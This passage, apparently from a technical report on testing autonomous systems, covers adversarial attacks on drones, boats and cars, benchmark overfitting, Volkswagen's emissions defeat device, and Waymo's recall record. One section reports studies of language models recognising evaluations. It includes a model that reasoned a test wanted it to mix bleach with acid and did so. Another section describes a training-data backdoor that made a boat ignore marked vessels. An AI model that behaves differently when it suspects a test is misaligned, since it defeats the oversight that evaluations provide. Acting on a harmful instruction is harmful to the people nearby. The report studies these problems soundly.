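Adaptive stress testing favours probable failures, so it needs to be changed before it can represent an attacker. An attacker doesn't care how rarely a pattern of sensor noise would occur by chance. The search should be limited to what an attacker could physically do and afford.

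### What a real adversary adds

An attacker can exploit knowledge of the monitor, as the 9 m error shows, and can also choose when to act. If a boat's 20-minute passage includes one minute in a narrow channel where stopping is dangerous, a random fault has a 5% chance of starting there, but an attacker can wait until the boat enters the channel. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes this danger for an autonomous vessel entering a busy port.

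Attackers can also interfere with several channels at once, so two sensors that would almost never fail together by chance offer little protection against someone who can disrupt both. Walter and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, but warn that an attacker might disable some of them to make the vessel rely too heavily on one that is easier to deceive. A trial that corrupts one sensor at a time would not reveal this weakness.

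Attackers can also target the fallback. A delivery rover that stops whenever its monitor detects an obstacle avoids many collisions, but anyone who can make it detect false obstacles can keep it from working or stop it somewhere dangerous. Singh and colleagues propose testing monitors for disruptive false interventions as well as missed ones. They also note that a software stop gives no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as other messages. An attacker who can block that queue, or spoof a sensor shared by the monitor and controller, defeats both the controller and its protection.

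Finally, attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Attackers who learn from each attempt will do better. They can also buy a copy of the machine, practise on it in private and use any weaknesses they find against every vehicle running the same software.

### When the field is harsher than the test

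In the war in Ukraine, drones designed for less hostile conditions have met an opponent who jams them, drowning out the signals from satellites and operators with radio noise. Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024) summarises an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that American drones were fragile and could not overcome Russian jamming. Executives at US drone companies said they had not expected the electronic warfare they met there. One of the companies, Skydio, had developed its drone in 2019 to meet the US military's communication standards.

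Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said that every class of US drone had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than other systems, according to The Kyiv Independent. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) heard much the same from every front-line drone unit she visited. American drones that the US military brought for testing earlier in the war could not overcome jamming or flew shorter distances than expected.

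These accounts, which come from interviews, show that meeting a communication standard from 2019 was not enough. They do not show that any of the drones had passed a realistic jamming trial. The manufacturers had prepared for a different adversary from the one their drones faced, and more trials against the same standard would not have revealed the mistake.

The HX-2, a strike drone made by the German company Helsing, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of jamming from ordinary faults. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, jamming near the front cut the links between the drones and their operators, and the model lacked some of the AI components intended for autonomous control. BB.LV's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026)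 adds that only 25% of the drones took off successfully in tests with a Ukrainian unit, and mentions mechanical trouble with the catapult, which jamming is unlikely to explain.

Helsing rejected many of these findings. The company told Kyiv Post it was confident that the HX-2's test performance would "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", including under electronic warfare. Germany's defence ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation Bloomberg had relied on.

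Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* reports a later count from a Ukrainian document, in which the drone hit its target in 5 of 14 cases. That result is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between 13% and 65%. The article attributes the misses mainly to technical problems, such as unstable video, and not to Russian air defences. But either a poor radio or jamming can make video unstable, and a count of hits cannot distinguish between them.

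#### Bringing the jamming to the test range

Developers often have nowhere to test their drones against serious jamming. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most commercial firms cannot get test space with the conditions their drones might face in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military, wants to change this. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes one of its trials in Alaska, where officials wanted to see whether drones could still find, follow and hit targets while their navigation and communication signals were disrupted.

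Testing drones against a physical jammer is much closer to reality than simulating a signal dropout, because real radio waves reach real antennas. But the test still differs from a real attack. Unless the jammer's operators are trying to defeat the drones, they will not change frequency when a drone finds a way around the jamming, or return a month later with better equipment.

Russia's response to Ukrainian air defences shows how quickly an adversary's changes can make a measured success rate obsolete. Ukraine had learned to intercept around 90% of Russia's propeller-driven attack drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. That rate came from thousands of real encounters, but Russia then made its drones faster. It launched about 450 drones with speeds of 240 to 500 km/h in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. When Ukraine invited manufacturers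 to test a new generation of interceptors in July, many proved difficult to control at high speed and some crashed.

Defenders adapt too, and the most robust changes remove the channel being attacked. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that 70% of the drones the National Guard uses now trail a fibre-optic cable, up from about 20%. The cable carries no radio signal to jam, so engineers have to test whether it snags or breaks, which is a much more ordinary problem than testing it against every possible jammer.

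Other drones keep operating without a link to the operator. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. Part of the improvement comes from relying less on the operator's skill, so the figures do not measure only resistance to jamming.

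Jamming also exposes a weakness in one of the most common fallbacks, which is to return home when contact is lost. A drone needs to know its position to do this, and a jammer may block satellite positioning as well as the radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the company KrattWorks that compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. It can use landmarks such as crossroads to find its way home, or fly on until it receives satellite signals again. A boat out of sight of land has no such landmarks. If it loses its satellite position, it must rely on its compass, speed log and inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time. Testers therefore need to block the signal for as long as an attacker might, because a one-minute dropout does not show how large the errors become later.

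### When real vehicles are harder to fool

Since 2017, researchers have shown that stickers or printed patterns can stop a neural network from recognising a traffic sign or make it detect one that is not there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial recognition system, in real driving conditions. Most later studies tested only academic models, and those that included a commercial car each tested only one car model.

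In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four popular car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each pattern against one of two public neural networks and hoped it would also work on the cars. They tested each car only with the signs it could recognise, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network, and drove past each one three times.

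Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when their attacks moved from one model to another.

Published success rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had used it successfully on a commercial car. The method with the lowest rate, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

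The 6.67% figure is roughly how often an attacker would succeed by choosing a method and a target at random, so it is a poor guide to the risk for an individual car owner. Someone who wanted to fool the vulnerable model could first try all six patterns on a similar car and then use one that worked. The best attack on that car and sign succeeded in all three runs. The 28 failures also don't rule out successful attacks, because three unsuccessful runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

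#### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign.

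Suppose a vehicle remembers any sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect one as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it throughout the approach only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attack that creates a false sign, because the attack has to succeed only once. If it has a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments, it succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker who knew the neural network completely.

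A monitor that remembers hazards involves the same trade-off, because its memory makes it harder for an adversary to hide a real obstacle but easier to trigger needless stops.

However, memory cannot fully explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' neural networks and the public ones probably also mattered.

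The conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 mph, so it had far more time to recognise the sign. In rain or at normal speed, the attacks might have worked better, or the patterns might have been harder for the camera to see. The experiment tested existing academic attacks on these cars without special preparation, so it does not show what someone could achieve by developing an attack for one particular car.

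### A red team at sea

Walter and colleagues at the University of Plymouth tested attacks on the Bauza, an uncrewed autonomous boat, in its working environment. The university operates the boat with the Royal Navy. People on shore normally control it by satellite link. If the link fails, a dropout protection module takes over and uses a neural network to look for objects in the front camera's view. If it detects none, the boat continues its mission. Otherwise, the boat stops and waits for the link to return.

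The module is thus both a monitor and a fallback, and it depends on a single camera. The team found no defences against attacks on the neural network and no other type of sensor to check the camera's output. The team tested the module in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory. For the most dangerous trials, it put the same neural network on a much smaller boat, the Yellow Tin, and a person kept control of the throttle.

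In the most effective attack, the team altered some of the network's training images before the boat left port, so that the network would ignore a vessel displaying a certain visual marker. The network otherwise behaved normally, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault. When the marker came into view at sea, the network failed to recognise the vessel and the boat hit it.

Conditions at sea changed how well the attack worked. The network detected the marker more reliably when the light came from behind the boat. Water droplets and salt on the camera housing made the attack less effective, but they also made the network worse at recognising vessels, so an operator could hardly count them as protection.

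Other attacks were less practical than their reputation suggests. Changing a single pixel can fool networks that classify small images, but it was less effective on the boat's high-resolution pictures, and changing 50 pixels had limited success. Such attacks also require access to the camera feed inside the boat. Walter and colleagues point out that anyone with that access could probably take over the boat more simply.

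They consider a printed patch on another vessel one of the most likely attacks because it requires no access to the boat. In their example, a patch hid a vessel that the network had otherwise detected. However, the team added this patch to the image digitally, so the result does not show that a printed one would still work with the spray, glare and movement that affected the marker.

Walter and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each attack, so their work gives no success rates. This matters little for the collision, since one success proves that the weakness exists. It matters more for the unsuccessful attacks, which may have had only a few tries. The team was also not fully independent, because one of its three members, Barrett, is the author it cites for the module under test. Inside knowledge can make a red team more effective, but a developer may share the blind spots that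 produced the weaknesses, and an outside team might have looked for weaknesses elsewhere.

The team also tested a defence that uses a second neural network to look for altered training images. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the images it flagged had been altered. That would help an engineer who already suspected tampering, but it is weak protection against an attacker, who could run the same kind of detector beforehand and keep only the images it misses.

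### Stating which attacker a test represents

No test covers every attacker, so a result applies only to the kind of attacker the test represents. The Department of Defense advises testers to attack a system repeatedly by varied routes and to adapt the attacks as they learn more about it. It also advises them to use realistic simulated opponents, including adversarial AI, check that each layer of defence works, and assess the consequences if an attack gets through. It recommends that dedicated red teams keep trying to make a system fail after the military has accepted it.

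The guidebook is advisory, and its section on adversarial testing sets no minimum effort or pass mark. According to the guidebook, few proven techniques exist for testing autonomous systems against these weaknesses, and testers' assumptions about adversaries may not match real threats. Data on how opponents would behave in a future war are unavailable. Those opponents also conceal their plans and mislead observers, so a simulated opponent built from intelligence reports may copy behavior that was meant to deceive.

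Analysis can find weaknesses that no simulated adversary has tried to exploit. The guidebook cites a team that was preparing to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews, the team listed the commands that could become dangerous if they came too early, too late or not at all, and worked out what could cause each problem. It found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre for handing control from the software back to a person might not be safe. The analysis concerned accidents, but engineers can apply the same method to security by asking who could make each command dangerous.

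Singh and colleagues provide a format for stating which attacker a test represents. Their threat model has six parts, shown here for the harbour boat:

| Part of the threat model | Harbour boat |
|---|---|
| Actor: goal, knowledge and capability | Wants to ground the boat, knows the 10 m limit, can transmit false satellite signals |
| Path | The satellite receiver |
| Boundary crossed | Between the outside world and the boat's sensors |
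| Target | The position estimate |
| Impact | Grounding |
| Control, its evidence and the remaining risk | Comparison with compass and log, results of trials with an adapting error, slow errors that mislead both estimates |

Filling in the first row is enough to distinguish this attacker, who has a goal and knows the limit, from a receiver that is merely drifting. Changing one entry can also change the verdict. For example, if the attacker can also jam the radio link, the people on shore cannot warn the boat, so the trials have to show that the boat can cope without their help.

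The threat model also covers attacks that corrupt the evidence. If testers record the boat's track with the same type of satellite receiver that the boat uses, their false signals may deceive both receivers, and the log will show the boat on its route even after it has left it. Testers need a separate reference, such as cameras on shore.

Singh and colleagues treat a claim as no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. They apply this rule to attack detectors tested on SWaT, a water-plant testbed with real controllers and instruments. Such a testbed can give strong evidence of how a detector behaves during the recorded attacks. It gives only weak evidence that the detector would protect another plant, which may have a different layout and different ways for attackers to get in.

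## Do results hold if the system was tuned to the test or can recognise it?

Test results can also overstate a system's performance even when there is no attacker. Developers may have tuned the system to the test scenarios, so that it handles those but fails in others. The system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test. New scenarios can expose excessive tuning, but a system that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too.

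### Familiar and unfamiliar scenarios

Researchers who use the CARLA simulator often train and test driving models on the same kinds of scenario. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes to measure how much this inflates the models' scores. Both routes in a pair have the same roads and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes that scenario in a specific way, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. They ran seven learned driving models on all the routes, with three random seeds.

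| Driving model | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −7.7 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −8.7 | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −6.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −14.0 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −17.4 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −27.0 | −31.8% |
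| Average | 63.0% | 48.0% | −15.0 | −22.8% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 22.8%, is therefore relative, and equals a drop of 15 percentage points. Orion lost the smallest share of its successes but still completed fewer unfamiliar routes than four of the other models, so a small relative drop doesn't make a model the best choice.

Many failures came from shortcuts the models had learned. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it cannot overlook them. It reliably avoided a construction site with traffic cones, but failed every time when the team removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. It also swerved around a harmless mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA's construction sites have cones. When a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models all failed, including TransFuser++,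 which has a laser scanner.

A monitor that measured the distance to the nearest solid object might have stopped that car, but Gerstenecker and colleagues tested the driving models alone, so their results do not show how much a safety architecture would help. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the unfamiliar scenarios are harder. A rule-based driver succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones, but the team had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios and gave it the simulator's internal data. Its score shows that the routes are passable but gives little evidence of how hard they are to perceive.

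### Tuning a monitor on its own test

Held-out scenarios play no part in training, design or tuning. They should differ in kind from the scenarios the developers used, because rerunning a familiar scenario with a new random seed mostly tests memory. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but the scenarios are public. A team that tries ten designs on them and publishes the best-scoring one has adapted to the benchmark without training on it.

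The same happens when engineers tune a monitor's limits on the runs they later report. Suppose a monitor intervenes if any of ten measurements, such as speed or tilt, exceeds its limit. The engineers record 30 normal runs and set each limit at the highest value they saw. The monitor then never intervenes needlessly in those 30 runs, but only because the engineers used the same runs to set the limits.

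On the next normal run, each measurement has a 1 in 31 chance of setting a new record. If the ten vary independently, the chance of a needless intervention is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{30}{31}\right)^{10}\approx 28\%$$

With a single limit it would be about 3%, so the more settings engineers tune, the less a perfect score means. Another 30 runs would almost certainly reveal the problem. The chance that all ten limits hold in the new runs is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in 1,000, because the record across both sets of runs is equally likely to fall in either set for each limit. If the engineers then adjust the limits to fit the new runs, they need a third set. Lee's drone study partly followed this practice by separately reporting the missions used to revise the shield.

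### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were being tested. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published speed profile. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers could not design an engine that would both meet the US limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the published profiles and cut emissions during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

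In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine software. When the engine started, the software checked that air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within limits, which were so wide that most ordinary drives met them. It then treated the drive as a test and compared the distance covered at each moment with stored profiles of official tests. Once the car had deviated from all of them, the software switched to road mode. Mistaking an ordinary drive for a test did little to undermine the deception, because the car just kept its emissions low for longer.

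In 2014, Volkswagen's engineers activated a check on the steering wheel, which a driver hardly needs to move during an emissions test on rollers. In the version Contag and colleagues examined, holding the wheel more than 20° off centre for a second helped rule out a test. General Motors had used a simpler cue in Cadillacs in the early 1990s, when official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so switching it on ruled out a test.

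The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the standard laboratory cycle. The university later confirmed that both were Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015). The project award was about $69,000, according to slides by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019).

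The measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. The third car, a BMW, also exceeded the limit about tenfold on hilly rural roads, though not on the other routes. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations.

A laboratory rover's controller would have similar cues, such as unusually steady position data or the same starting point on every run. A learned controller could learn to depend on them without anyone intending it.

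### Can language models tell tests from real use?

Developers have begun to use language models as high-level robot controllers, and these models can often recognise an evaluation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. The models achieved 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. Needham and colleagues had reported up to 0.83 in 2025 on a different collection of transcripts.

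These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and the question itself may prompt suspicion. Some models also suggest, without being asked, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of safety tests for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A model can also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in all six.

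Recognising a test distorts the results only if it changes the system's behaviour. Researchers can check this by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model cooperate more with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The model therefore probably looked somewhat safer in misuse tests than it would have without those signals. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppressing a signal can disturb other parts of the network.

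#### Models that control robots

The closest evidence for robots comes from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which tested six models on eleven tasks with a hidden hazard. In one task, following an ordinary instruction to make up a buffer solution would mix bleach with hydrochloric acid. In some episodes the model gave a single answer or plan, and in others it chose the robot's actions step by step, in text or with a simulated arm. Where its reasoning was visible, the model seemed to suspect a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of the step-by-step ones.

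Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but part of the difference may come from the type of episode, because suspicion was more common in single-answer episodes, where models acted unsafely less often anyway. Suspicion can also make a model less careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation that "probably wants the pour done" and poured the bleach into the acid.

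No one seems to have published a demonstration of a physical robot whose controller recognises a test and changes its behaviour. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks, defences and evaluation for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and its table of contents has no heading on test recognition. Because there is so little research, the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that this does not happen.

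### What changes for a safety architecture

A monitor that compares a distance with a limit applies the same rule in tests and in use, unless someone adds code to detect tests, as Volkswagen did. But the rate of harm also depends on how many unsafe commands the primary controller sends and what kind, and both may differ in use.

Suppose a monitor misses one in 1,000 abrupt errors but one in 20 slow ones, such as a gradual drift towards a wall. In tests, the controller makes an unsafe error once in 100 hours, and 1% of these errors are slow. The monitor then misses about 0.15% of all errors, and harm occurs about once in 67,000 hours. In use, the controller makes an unsafe error once in 20 hours, and 20% of these errors are slow. The same monitor now misses about 1.1% of all errors, and harm occurs about once in 1,850 hours, which is 36 times as often as in tests.

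Testers can avoid part of this problem by provoking both abrupt and slow errors themselves and measuring how often the monitor misses each kind. They still won't know how often each kind occurs in use, so a team that has seen the controller only in tests should not use a low error rate in those tests to justify a weaker monitor.

### Remedies and their limits

An independent body can keep some scenarios hidden from developers and report only the final result. This protects against tuning as long as developers cannot keep resubmitting until they pass. It protects less well against software that recognises when it is being tested. An unpublished speed profile would probably have exposed Volkswagen's earlier software, which looked for a close match to known tests. The later version also combined the steering check with much looser profiles, one of which fitted ten known test cycles, so it might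 have treated even a secret laboratory cycle as a test.

Testers can also make hidden scenarios look more like ordinary work. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two routine tasks before the hazard. Even if a model suspects a test, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that its behaviour may still be representative if the same task would also make it suspicious in real use.

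Unannounced field checks measure the system during its ordinary work. Choosing the vehicle at random is not enough. US regulators already tested random and targeted selections of cars in use (ICCT, 2015), but a randomly chosen Volkswagen would still have passed the test on the published laboratory cycle. To check a delivery rover this way, inspectors would have to record normal trips with their own instruments, without telling the operator which trips they had chosen.

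Field checks worked well for emissions because the excess was large and occurred on most drives. A dangerous failure that happens once in thousands of hours will rarely appear in a few dozen trips. Inspectors also cannot put a real child in a rover's path to see whether it stops, so the most dangerous situations are the hardest to test without the system detecting the test.

Comparing test logs with operating logs covers many more hours. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar in all but one evaluation, though the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For a safety architecture, engineers can compare how often the monitor intervenes, and which commands trigger it, in tests and in operation. They should match the conditions first, because rain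 or heavier traffic can change both measures even if the system does not recognise the test.

In the worked example, interventions would become about five times as frequent, which engineers would soon notice. The slow errors would be easier to overlook, because those the monitor misses never appear in its list of interventions. The logs therefore also need to include the machine's full track and commands, so that someone can search for near misses.

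Building tests from operating logs makes them more realistic, but traces of their origin can remain. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones from the model under test, but models still rated the conversations differently depending on which company's model had originally taken part.

Inspecting a system's software can reveal test detection that outside tests miss. Contag and colleagues automatically searched 926 versions of engine software and found that 406 contained a potential defeat device, the regulators' term for software that behaves differently when it detects a test. The search was possible because engineers had written the test detector as explicit rules, which a neural network does not have. Classifiers trained on a network's internal activity can show that it distinguishes tests from real use, but not that this affects its next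 command.

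## What has operation revealed that testing had missed?

In service, a machine meets situations that no tester chose, so its service record is a check on all the earlier test results. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has behaved in service much as expected from its test flights. Waymo's driverless taxis crash far less often than human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Both mistakes continued after the company released a fix.

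### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets

Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, and hard manoeuvres can make a pilot lose consciousness. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines satellite positions with a digital map of the terrain and pulls the jet up if the pilot does not. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system grew out of nearly three decades of research at Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force, and flight tests began in 2009.

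Air Combat Command reports that by the autumn of 2010, the test team had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives slightly different totals of about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours, or about one every five minutes. The last flight crossed Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. NASA later adapted the method from the large vehicle to a small drone.

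The Air Force fielded the system in 2014 and had it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. In May 2016 it saved a trainee from an allied country who had passed out during a training manoeuvre. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that the system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. The test campaign had produced about 140 recoveries for each aircraft saved in almost nine years of service.

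The simple formula for trials without a failure gives an upper limit of 0.18% on the failure rate after 1,670 pull-ups. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal flights into terrain, which implies a failure rate of 2%, about ten times that limit. Some difference is to be expected, because test pilots flew planned dives, whereas pilots in service can get into trouble in other ways or use the override that Defence Blog mentions.

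The fleet record cannot yet confirm the 98%. Neither Castrejon nor the laboratory reports how many jets fitted with the system have hit the ground, or why it failed to save them. Even if none have, 12 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and confirming 98% would take about 150. The saves show that the system works for real pilots in real emergencies, but a full list of losses would now be more useful evidence than another save.

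Several features made this system unusually easy to test. It guards against a single hazard, the ground, which is already mapped. Testers could create the danger whenever they liked by diving at the ground. An unconscious pilot is also an easy primary controller to override, because the pilot does not resist the fallback. The developers paid as much attention to needless interventions as to missed ones, and in 2019 a test pilot was still flying an F-35C low over West Virginia to check for false warnings. The tests still missed some problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the squadron that flew the system before the fleet received it still tests fixes to issues found in the field.

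### How Waymo tests its cars, and how they have done

Waymo enters a new city in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo (2023) also cites two kinds of study as evidence of safety. In crash reconstruction, engineers rebuild a fatal human crash in simulation and replace one of the drivers with the driving software. In collision-avoidance testing, they compare the software with a model of a driver whom Waymo describes as unimpaired, with eyes always on the hazard.

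Both methods are good at showing whether a car brakes or swerves in time, but less suited to finding mistakes that human drivers seldom make. People rarely die because they misread a row of traffic cones, so tests built from human crashes will contain few such rows.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Based on the published rates, they were in about 182 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

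An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%, over about 50 million earlier miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Both analyses rely on federal crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies, so they are not wholly separate. The institute also found that the rate of crashes of any severity that a person would normally report to the police was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

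Jacobs lists reasons for caution in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes hurt fewer people. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. These points make the exact percentage uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all of such a large difference.

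Neither comparison covers freeways, a more important limit for what followed. Waymo's human benchmark leaves them out, and the Institute's data end in 2024, before Waymo first carried passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its strong record until then came from a different kind of road.

### What the recall filings say

When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In three of its filings, Waymo explains in some detail what went wrong. None of them lists the tests the software had passed before release, so we can only infer whether Waymo had tested a given situation.

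#### School buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no trouble with school buses until the company released software on 20 August 2025 that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, about a week after Waymo broadly deployed the release.

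The cars did stop at first, so Waymo must have prepared for school buses. The fault was in the interaction between an old feature and a new predictor, each of which may have passed its own tests. A test that ended once the car had stopped would also have missed the fault.

Waymo issued a fix in November 2025 after validation that was described in the filing as successful. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is the clearest sign in Waymo's record that a test result did not carry over to the road. Whether a simulator was at fault is still uncertain, because the later violations may have had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

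#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The safety architecture detected the hazard, but its response was too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes no final fix. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

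#### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a freeway lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

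These 13 entries happened on only three days. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, and a single test vehicle cannot show this pattern. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at the same row of cones.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the cars near them. Nine days of ordinary driving could have provided little evidence of whether it worked. Entries had occurred on three days out of 38. At the same amount of driving, Waymo would need roughly 38 days without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and more than a year to show that it had fallen tenfold. Waymo presumably relied on simulation and supervised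 drives, but the filing does not describe them.

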